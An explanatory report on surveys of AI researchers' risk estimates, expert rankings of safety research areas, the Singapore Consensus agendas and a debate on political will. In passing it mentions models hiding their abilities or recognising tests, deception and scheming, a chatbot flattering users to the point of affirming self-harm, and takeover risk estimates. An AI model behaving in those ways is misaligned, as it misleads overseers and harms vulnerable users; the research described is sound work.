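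Papers that address the other field are more likely to discuss values than those that don't. Moral reasoning, or work on which values a system should follow, is a subject of 31% of bridging papers and 31% of confrontational ones, but only 10% of disengaged ones. A bridging paper might use a safety technique to train a model on moral principles and discuss whose principles to use. A confrontational one might deny that conflicting values can be combined into a single target. A fifth of disengaged papers cover how to make systems robust against attack, but none of the 59 bridging or 32 confrontational papers do.

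Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to classify the positions that the 163 papers in the rare modes took on particular risks and remedies. Of the 1,254 positions it recorded, 71% endorsed the point, 26% accepted it with conditions and 1.4% disputed it. No human checked these classifications against an independent reading. If they are roughly right, even papers that attack the other field tend to dispute its priorities rather than the existence of the dangers it describes.

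Safety and ethics researchers could learn most from each other by studying how their safeguards interact, because a safeguard that one field recommends can undo the work of the other. Filters that reduce abusive language have made models more biased against the minorities who are often its targets. Researchers have also proved that it is harder to build a system that both resists attack and protects privacy than one that does either alone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want systematic studies of such conflicts and whom they harm.

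## What AI researchers say worries them, 2016 to 2026

Only about 6% of the conference papers that Roytburg and Miller searched were about safety or ethics, so learning what most AI researchers fear requires surveys. Much of the apparent conflict between the survey results comes from differences in the questions. In a 2023 survey, half of the respondents put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5% or more. In a 2024 survey, about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. In late 2025, a panel of experts gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

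### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It had not published the 2024 results by October 2025, when Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explained the method in the group's *FAQ*. In 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and paid respondents $50. It heard from 2,778 of them, or 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

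Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Nearly all also got a more general question about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| What the 2023 survey asked | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
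| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Assuming such machines will exist, chance that their long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. If six people answer 5% and four answer 33%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%. People who say researchers put the risk at 5% and people who say 16% may both be quoting the first row.

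The second row is odd because respondents gave a higher probability to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI in general, which includes it. No respondent contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version of the question. Perhaps naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. The same gap appeared in 2022.

Small changes in wording shifted other answers much more. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The form of the question also mattered. People asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while the answers of people asked to give the chance for fixed years implied 34 years.

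In the most extreme case, from a different study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates estimated existential risk from AI as nearly a million times lower when the researchers first showed them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that its respondents write 5% when they mean something tiny, since a person who thinks the chance is 0.0001% would more naturally round it to 0% or 1%. That seems right, but it doesn't show that 5% is a considered estimate.

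Surveys also differ in the outcome they ask about and the deadline they set. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares its results with those of several other surveys. In 2022, Karger's team asked only about extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among its AI experts and 0.38% among its superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. In another 2022 survey, 36% of researchers who study language with computers agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

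The 2023 respondents were more concerned about false information than about extinction. About half of them rated eleven scenarios for the next thirty years, and 86% of this group thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 79% for manipulation of public opinion, and 73% each for dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses and for authoritarian rulers controlling their populations. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh when Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern. More than half of those asked also thought that people's worries about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

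The share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. The survey defined safety research as any work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, including policy research. For half of the 2023 respondents, the examples also included work on bias, which made no difference to the answers. The 70% figure therefore doesn't favor either side in the dispute between safety and ethics researchers.

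### Objections to the questions and the sample

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take a survey of AI researchers in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In particular, some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will one day exist, which not every researcher believes.

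He is right about the last row of the table. However, the three extinction questions do not state that assumption, and their medians were just as high and their means higher, so the assumption probably did not produce the 5%. The comparison is imperfect because the general question made respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have lowered their estimates for the extreme ones, and because the extinction questions came at the end, after respondents had spent some time thinking about such machines.

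Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and the survey doesn't ask them to defend their numbers. This complaint is harder to answer than his other one, and Grace largely agrees that the forecasts are unreliable. She replies that policy always rests on guesses about the future, and that the answers disprove a common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. Her reply is a good defence of the survey as a study of opinion, but it gives no reason to treat 5% as a measurement of the danger.

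Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a paper from November 2026, asked 241 language models the first question in the table and also asked for the most likely cause. Almost all named loss of control. The models learned from human writing, including much about AI risk, so their answers are hardly independent of human opinion.

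Margaret Mitchell, whom Google dismissed in 2021, pointed out that the six venues did not include the two main AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, as she had ignored hers. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought extremely bad outcomes were, but the survey leaves out ethics researchers who never publish at technical venues.

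Other critics note that the funders have links to effective altruism, which has made AI risk one of its main causes. The results could also be biased if worried researchers were more likely to reply. But the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, so few left in protest. More tellingly, respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%, so campaigners did not produce that number. But 85% of those invited did not take part, and this check can't show what people like Dietterich would have answered.

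A self-selected audience can give very different answers from AI Impacts' respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to an event at Harvard University. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% band. The organisers had changed the wording slightly, offered bands instead of a blank space, and asked more than two years after AI Impacts did, so self-selection accounts for an unknown share of the gap.

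### Priorities in 2019

An older survey, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), asked researchers which issues companies and governments should manage carefully over the next ten years. In September and October 2019, 524 researchers responded, 17% of those contacted. The five issues they rated most important were bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving vehicles, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance. So the COMPAS dispute and the accident research of 2016 had both influenced mainstream researchers before ChatGPT existed.

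Zhang and colleagues compared the ratings with a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. The public placed more importance than researchers on making AI "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". It also cared more about unemployment and bias in hiring. The widest gap was over competition between the United States and China, which the public rated 2.52 out of 3 and researchers 1.77. Researchers may still have accepted the danger but doubted that careful management would help.

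The two groups also trusted different institutions. On a scale from 0 to 3, researchers working in the United States rated their trust in the American military to shape AI in the public interest at 0.73, compared with 1.56 among the public. Researchers trusted the United Nations more than the public did, at 1.74 compared with 1.06. Nearly a third of the researchers said they would resign, or threaten to, if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. As in the later AI Impacts surveys, a large majority (68%) wanted safety research, again broadly defined, to have more priority.

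### The University College London survey

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), at University College London, thought that asking for probabilities hid what researchers cared about. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and left a blank space for the answer. They invited 99,516 people who had written preprints on AI and analysed 4,260 completed surveys, of which 3,718 contained an answer to this question. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into categories, then the team discussed these and sorted the rest by hand. An answer could go into up to three categories, so the percentages in the full list add up to more than 100%. The table shows a selection.

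| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

No single worry dominates. The 3.4% for existential risk amounts to about 126 people, though that figure depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories and that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future AI. Existential risk, alignment and control, superintelligent AI, unspecified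 safety fears and disempowerment add up to 12.0%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into two of these categories. Fears about how people use AI were still much more common, with nearly 25% of the answers mentioning malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

Respondents who worried about malicious use may have had severe harms in mind. Few described the use they meant, and the category would probably include fear of terrorists with an engineered virus as well as fear of spam.

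Respondents' answers varied with their opinions about the future of the technology. Fifty-one percent thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. The survey did not define the term, which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype, compared with 1% and 10% of those who disagreed. Women named bias twice as often as men (8% to 4%).

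O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started their survey. They offered no payment and expect some self-selection. AI Impacts puts their rate at 4% and contrasts it with its own 15%, but the 4% counts only the responses that O'Donovan's team analysed, while the 15% counts anyone who answered any question. A fairer comparison is the share who finished, which was about 5% for the O'Donovan survey and 14% for the AI Impacts one. AI Impacts also checked how its respondents differed from people who had not replied.

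The data are also old. Respondents answered between 20 June and 22 July 2024, but the paper came out in March 2026, and opinion among AI researchers can shift quickly. Between AI Impacts' surveys in the summer of 2022 and October 2023, respondents' estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier.

### Researchers and the British public

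The London team took some of its questions from 2023 surveys of the British public, and found that researchers and the public agreed more about harms than about benefits. From a list of harms, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less contact between people.

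Most researchers (87%) thought AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Among the public, 36% did not think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. On average, researchers cared less than the public did about having AI systems explain their decisions.

The researchers came from 92 countries and the members of the public only from Britain, but the British researchers answered much as the others did. On this evidence, misplaced worries do not explain the public's distrust of AI. People may distrust it because they expect little benefit from it, and more information about the dangers would not change that expectation.

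### How 5% and 3% can both be true

A group of 100 researchers might all think there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause extinction and a 90% chance that it will fill the next election with lies. If they are asked for the probability of extinction, their median answer will be 5%. If they are asked for their greatest worry, 97 might name the lies and three might name extinction. Their views are the same in both cases, but in the first everyone has to consider a danger that the survey's organisers chose, while the second counts only the people who rank that danger above all others.

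The two results are therefore consistent, but the low ranking of extinction still needs explaining. A 5% chance of eight billion deaths equals 400 million expected deaths. A researcher who believed the 5% estimate and ranked dangers by likelihood multiplied by severity would normally put extinction far above misinformation, and evidently most don't. Some may care less about harms that seem distant. Others may think that little can be done yet, which would fit another finding by Grace and colleagues. More than half of their respondents said it was an important problem that advanced AI might do exactly what people ask for and not what they want, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

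Others may have meant something milder than extinction when they gave 5%. AI Impacts admits that it can't tell how much of the probability was for literal extinction rather than disempowerment, and that the share for extinction may be low. Many people may also have written down 5% because it seemed a sensible number for something unlikely, and never relied on it again.

### Does knowing the arguments make researchers worry?

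In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested the idea that researchers who dismiss catastrophic risk have just never studied it. He asked 111 people, about 10% of those who received his email, how well they knew certain technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives average agreement with five of the statements.

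| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
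| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Academics and industry engineers differ widely from safety researchers on whether the risks are overstated. But the last two rows show that academics and engineers are not hostile to safety work, and industry respondents were the least likely to call it a waste of time. Across the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

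The averages in the safety column appear to come from only seven people, since each is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11 divided by 7, for instance). Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship under which Field ran the survey. They cannot represent safety researchers as a whole. A separate survey covers leaders in AI safety.

Many respondents did not know the main ideas of safety research. Instrumental convergence is one of the steps in Bostrom's argument, and 63% of all respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Among those who knew scalable oversight, one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", 15% agreed that people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

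Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but his data support this only weakly. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a −0.23 correlation with the belief that risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The cause could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Safety researchers both know the terms and are worried, so even a few of them in the sample would produce some correlation.

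Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents read either a short passage by Stuart Russell on alignment or an ordinary news article about AI, then answered questions about the nine statements again. Opinions hardly changed in either group. If ignorance were the main obstacle, a clear explanation from a leading computer scientist might have changed more minds, though people can learn only so much from a few minutes of reading.

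### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers in between. In September 2025, 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries gave ratings and, if they wished, reasons. In October they saw charts of everyone's ratings, read the reasons and could revise their own ratings. They did the same in November, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. The procedure makes it harder for a well-known expert to sway the group, and it clears up disagreements that come only from different readings of a definition.

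The study covered 24 risks. Experts rated only those they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause over the next five years. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

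Without new safeguards, the average estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With them, it was above 5% for all 24 and above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. The table gives both estimates for some of the risks with the highest chances.

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
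|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These numbers are much higher than AI Impacts' 5% and cover a shorter period, but a catastrophe here can be far smaller than extinction. It means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (about $12.50 for each person on Earth), or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy or privacy. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that in a year. They acknowledge that the kinds of catastrophe are not equally bad and that experts may have imagined different ones.

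The probabilities of the 18 risks also can't be added together. With a 10% chance for each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they all described the same event. The experts didn't estimate the combined chance, and several risks clearly overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone build a biological weapon fits both of the first two rows.

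The figures probably overstate what AI researchers in general believe. They are averages, so a few very worried people can raise them, as in the AI Impacts survey. Some of the experts volunteered for the study, and all of them specialise in AI risk, a field that people who think the risk trivial seldom choose. They also have no record as forecasters. Comparing the two assumptions is somewhat more informative, because the same people made both estimates. They expected ordinary safeguards to cut the danger from competition by more than half, but the danger from concentrated power by only about two-fifths. Some of them argued that whoever controls the most powerful systems is also best placed to keep that control.

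When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, they spread their choices widely, as the London respondents had. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. The risks that concerned the experts most were not always the ones they rated most severe. Overreliance on AI, for example, came eighth for concern but twentieth for severity.

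The experts also rated ordinary users, and people affected by AI who may never use it, as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but gave them little or moderate responsibility for preventing those risks. They rated the companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable. They assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues see an incentive problem here, because a developer who slows down to be careful bears the burden alone while everyone benefits. Public authorities might correct this by making developers liable for harm or requiring them to insure against it. Many of the researchers in the London survey might accept such a rule, since two-thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects.

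## What safety researchers want studied, 2025 and 2026

Funders can't decide what to pay for just by knowing which dangers worry researchers. A researcher may fear an engineered virus most and still think the next $10 million would achieve more if spent on tests that catch a chatbot hiding what it can do. In 2025 a group of experts rated research areas one by one, and scientists from rival companies and countries met in Singapore to write a common agenda. By 2026 some people in the field thought it needed campaigners more than it needed researchers.

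### A ranking of research areas

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas under 20 headings. They invited 515 researchers, many of them authors of leading papers in those areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Each chose the headings they knew about and rated the areas under them from 1 to 5 on two measures. *Importance* was how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. *Tractability* was how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The final score multiplies the two:

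promise = average importance × average tractability

The highest possible score is 25. Multiplying favours areas that do fairly well on both measures. For example, an area with 3.5 and 3.5 scores 12.25, while one with 5 and 2 scores 10. The table shows the top six areas, the bottom three and one from the middle.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
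| 1 | Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 or 4 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
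| 5 | Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 6 | Finding hidden or untested abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| 44 | Controlling who can get at a model | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |
| 74 | Why models with far more parameters than they seem to need still work | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3 |
| 75 | Which solutions training methods tend to favour | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 | 3 |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training finds good settings | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

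O'Brien and colleagues count nine of the top 15 areas as being about evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm, while the theory of machine learning is at the bottom. The two-year limit partly explains this, because it favours work that quickly produces something measurable. But theory did worst on importance. The raters thought $10 million would advance research on oversized models more than it would advance access controls, yet they ranked that research far lower because they didn't expect it to prevent many disasters. A company can use a test for weapons knowledge this year to decide whether to release a model, though the test doesn't make the model any safer. A theorem about training might eventually help somebody build a safer one.

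Theory aimed directly at safety ranked higher and divided raters more. Designing systems that engineers can prove are safe came 45th, and its 12 raters disagreed more than the raters of any other area.

The exact order means little. Three people rated the importance of the winning area, and all gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, it would have scored 19.83 and come third. The sixth place is more reliable, because 16 people rated that area and their answers varied little. The raters also chose their own subjects, so a high score partly shows how keen specialists are on what they already do.

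O'Brien and colleagues also made a slip in their list of the 15 "most promising" areas. They say that all 15 average at least 4 on both measures, but two average less than 4 on tractability. Two other areas meet this threshold but are not on the list. One of them, work on AI that respects people's differing values, ranked 19th with exactly 4 on each measure.

The ranking leaves out 29 areas that too few people rated, including all 20 on fairness, ethics, accountability and privacy. Among these are how to reconcile conflicting definitions of fairness, which was the problem in the COMPAS dispute, and how to stop AI from concentrating power. Hardly any experts answered the questions on these areas, so the omission doesn't show that they think such work unimportant. Of those who described their background, 84% worked in machine learning or computer science. Even with more raters, the definition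 of importance would have counted against some of these areas, because a risk score that keeps thousands of harmless people in jail, for example, may not kill anybody.

Access control had high importance but low tractability, the opposite of theory. Other security work, such as protecting hardware and software supply chains, had a similar gap. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments fund this work, because it probably needs more money and time than private donors usually offer.

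### The Singapore Consensus

A list that doesn't rank anything is easier to agree on. On 26 April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss one. They came from universities, government safety institutes and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A committee of eight, among them Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing, had written a draft and revised it after several rounds of comments. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, sorted the research into three areas:

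- *Risk assessment* is finding out how likely and how severe a harm is.
- *Development* is deciding what a system should do, building it to do that, and checking the result.
- *Control* is watching a system in use and stepping in when it goes wrong.

A bank launching a customer chatbot would need all three. Before the launch, it would test whether a stranger can talk the chatbot into revealing an account number. It would also train the chatbot to refuse such requests. After the launch, it would monitor for suspicious conversations and keep a way to shut the chatbot off.

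Song and colleagues left policy research out of their agenda and called technical solutions necessary but not sufficient. They thought rivals could cooperate on part of the agenda because some safety knowledge gives nobody much of an advantage. Boeing and Airbus, for example, compete for customers but share safety information because a crash is bad for both.

The experts met again in Singapore in May 2026. IMDA, the government agency that hosted them, says on its page *International Scientific Exchange 2026* that the agenda needed updating because models had improved, companies were expected to use many more agents, and AI-made sexual images, scams and cyberattacks had increased. The revised agenda, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), came out in July and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

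Its main change was to add a fourth area, *societal resilience*, which means preparing society for the failures and misuse that safeguards don't stop. In 2025 this was one paragraph at the end of the chapter on control. Bengio and colleagues say the growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough. The clearest example is open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. They estimate that these models are only three to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Once a criminal has a copy, its maker can't withdraw it or monitor its use, and the criminal can switch off its filters. Society then has to rely on other defences, such as fixing the hospital software it might attack or checking who is ordering DNA from laboratories.

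Some of the new chapter's material was already in the 2025 edition, which listed methods for tracing AI-made pictures and tracking computer chips under "control".

Bengio and colleagues also sorted their priorities by policy area, to help funders and officials.

| Policy area | Some of the research they want |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Harder tests of hacking ability, and faster repair of software flaws |
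| Biological and chemical weapons | Studies of how much AI helps an attacker, and screening of DNA orders |
| Child safety and sexual images | Filters that keep abuse material out of training data, and tools that detect fakes |
| Mental health and consumer protection | Ways to stop chatbots endorsing harmful beliefs, and trials of their effect on users |
| AI agents in the economy | Ways to contain an agent's mistakes and trace its actions |
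| Open-weight models | Safeguards that survive alteration, and worst-case tests before release |
| Loss of control and automated AI development | Tests that still work when a model recognises them, and checks on AI that supervises other AI |

The last row depends heavily on oversight research, the study of how people can check and correct systems that work faster or know more than they do. Bengio and colleagues want more of it but warn that companies could also use it to build systems that nobody can reliably check. The more abstract work has become less prominent here too. The 2025 chapter on control discussed corrigible designs, which would let people change a system's goals or switch it off. The 2026 chapter doesn't discuss them, although a companion report on agents covers ways to interrupt agents.

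Bengio and colleagues report a high level of agreement on priorities but say that not all contributors agree on how to rank them. The steering committee included people from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and from the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in 2023. Both groups can endorse harder tests of hacking ability and checks on AI that supervises other AI, but they might disagree if a government could afford only one of the two, and the agenda has no guidance on which to choose. The contributors also note that they wrote in English and that billions of people who don't use AI had no part in the discussion.

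### Which ethics concerns are included

Child safety and mental health each have their own policy area in the 2026 edition, and the evidence for both is about people AI has already harmed. Bengio and colleagues cite a UNICEF finding that 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported in a single year that someone had turned pictures of them into sexual deepfakes. They consider the science in this area fairly mature. The main gaps are common standards, wider use of existing tools, and safeguards that people can't easily remove.

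The concern about mental health is that when companies train chatbots to give answers users approve of, the chatbots can learn to agree even with users who are delusional or suicidal. In April 2025 OpenAI's own tests reportedly failed to detect that its model GPT-4o had become excessively flattering, even affirming self-harm in some cases. Bengio and colleagues want trials that start small and expand gradually, as trials of medicines do. They also cite a study of Reddit posts about ChatGPT in which talk of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before journalists reported on it, which suggests that counting such posts is an easy way to notice a harm early.

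Other concerns get much less attention. Discrimination has no policy area. Privacy, jobs and inequality appear mainly in lists of effects to measure. None of the seven areas covers the carbon emissions that "Stochastic Parrots" warned about, or the working conditions of people who label training data.

The agenda's scope partly explains this. It covers technical research on general-purpose AI, which excludes courts' risk scores, programs that guess gender from photographs, and self-driving cars. But a company can use a general-purpose language model to sort job applications, and that model can treat women unfairly. The scope doesn't explain why the policy areas leave this out but include sexual deepfakes. One reason may be that a company can reduce deepfakes with a filter, whereas people would have to agree on what counts as fair hiring before a company could fix unfair hiring.

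Bengio and colleagues are aware of this kind of criticism and warn against "pluralism washing", in which engineers build a model that reflects many viewpoints and so draw attention away from bias and unequal power. They cite several critics of AI on this point but don't turn the warning into a research programme.

One of the mental health priorities, finding users who may be vulnerable, could worry a privacy researcher, because a company would have to analyse what people tell a chatbot about their despair. Some of the experts who answered O'Brien and colleagues had a similar worry about the monitoring of agents. They thought it was close to ordinary surveillance and wanted it kept out of governments' direct control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had asked for studies of how one field's safeguards can damage the other's aims, and this would be a good case to start with.

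### What 59 safety leaders would pay for

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only event for people who work on existential risk, surveyed attendees about risks and resources. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. Their estimates of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Some respondents distinguished sharply between the two outcomes, and one put the probability of extinction itself below 10%.

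The median is five times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, though the question was worded differently and these respondents had chosen to work on the danger. The answers about resources are more useful because they show what people who already take the danger seriously think is wrong with the current effort.

The organisers asked whether the field should work more or less on several dangers, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Respondents gave the strongest support to work on people who use AI to seize power, for example a ruler whose automated police never refuse an order. It averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more of it. The specialists in the 2025 Delphi study also ranked the centralisation of power near the top of their concerns. Work on AI systems that seize power for themselves, the danger Bostrom wrote about, averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected AI to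 be able to do most jobs by 2032 leaned towards more of this work, and those who expected it later wanted less.

Respondents could also pick up to three kinds of work that should get significantly more resources. The top choices were advocacy, policy and governance, campaigns aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15%, or about nine people, picked technical safety research, which ranked 10th of 14. If everyone had made three choices at random, each option would have got about 21%, so technical research was picked somewhat less often than chance would predict. But because the question was about extra resources, someone who thinks technical research matters most but already has plenty of good people would reasonably pick something else.

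One commenter on the published results objected that the organisers had chosen guests who largely shared the outlook of one circle within effective altruism, which he thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. He said the organisers polled these guests after giving them a reading list in which prominent members of that circle argued for more work on human takeovers, then presented the result as what leaders in the field believe. He also found the −0.14 hard to interpret, because some people may have voted for more of everything while others assumed a fixed budget and had to cut something.

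An organiser replied that it was fair for an event about existential risk to select people who care about it. The organiser added that guests' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading any, though the organiser didn't have full data on this. Another commenter thought the reply missed the point, because campaigners for a pause and machine learning academics can also worry about existential risk, and the important question was whether the sharpest critics from each camp attended. One attendee thought that about half of the five camps this commenter named were decently represented.

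The reply deals fairly well with the complaint about the memos, but less well with the one about who was invited. Comparing answers from people who had and hadn't read the memos would test the first complaint, but it would still leave out people who weren't invited.

### Is political will scarcer than research?

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from mid-2026, argues for the preference expressed at the summit. Its author runs CeSIA, a think tank that talks to policymakers about AI risk, and tells readers to give the argument less weight for that reason.

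The argument starts from measures that companies could take now but don't. The group SaferAI rates how well AI companies manage risk. Anthropic scores highest, at 35%, and a company that adopted every good practice found at any of its rivals would score 59%. The essay also quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who used to think that solving misalignment would take deep new insights. He now thinks that about 40 known measures, none of them very hard, might deal with much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or willingness to adopt.

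One argument is that governments could make companies act but mostly don't see the danger. By one guess, most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI, 518 contain the word "cyber", 15 "superintelligence" and one "takeover". Yet AI governance in the United States has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Industry is better at getting meetings with policymakers. Senior European Commission staff held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, 84 with companies and 12 with civil society.

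*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* uses estimates from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, to show what political will could achieve. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if companies carry on roughly as now, and at 7% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. He has since narrowed the gap between the two estimates.

Bengio and colleagues agree with part of this. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but that market incentives had not been enough to get companies to use them, and that scientific progress may not be the main bottleneck. Deepfakes of children are a clear example, because the tools to prevent them largely exist.

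The claim is weaker for other dangers. SaferAI's figures suggest that copying the best existing practices would raise the leading company's score from 35% to 59%. The other 41 points are for things no company does yet, some of which may be beyond what anyone knows how to do. Open-weight models still have no effective safeguard against deliberate misuse. No existing test can rule out that a model has some harmful ability, so even a minister convinced of the danger couldn't require a company to pass one. The policy manager who told Bo and colleagues that the studies needed for AI policy were missing would probably disagree that "we already know enough to act". Of the 53 experts who answered O'Brien and colleagues, 52 rated at least one research area 4 or higher on both measures.

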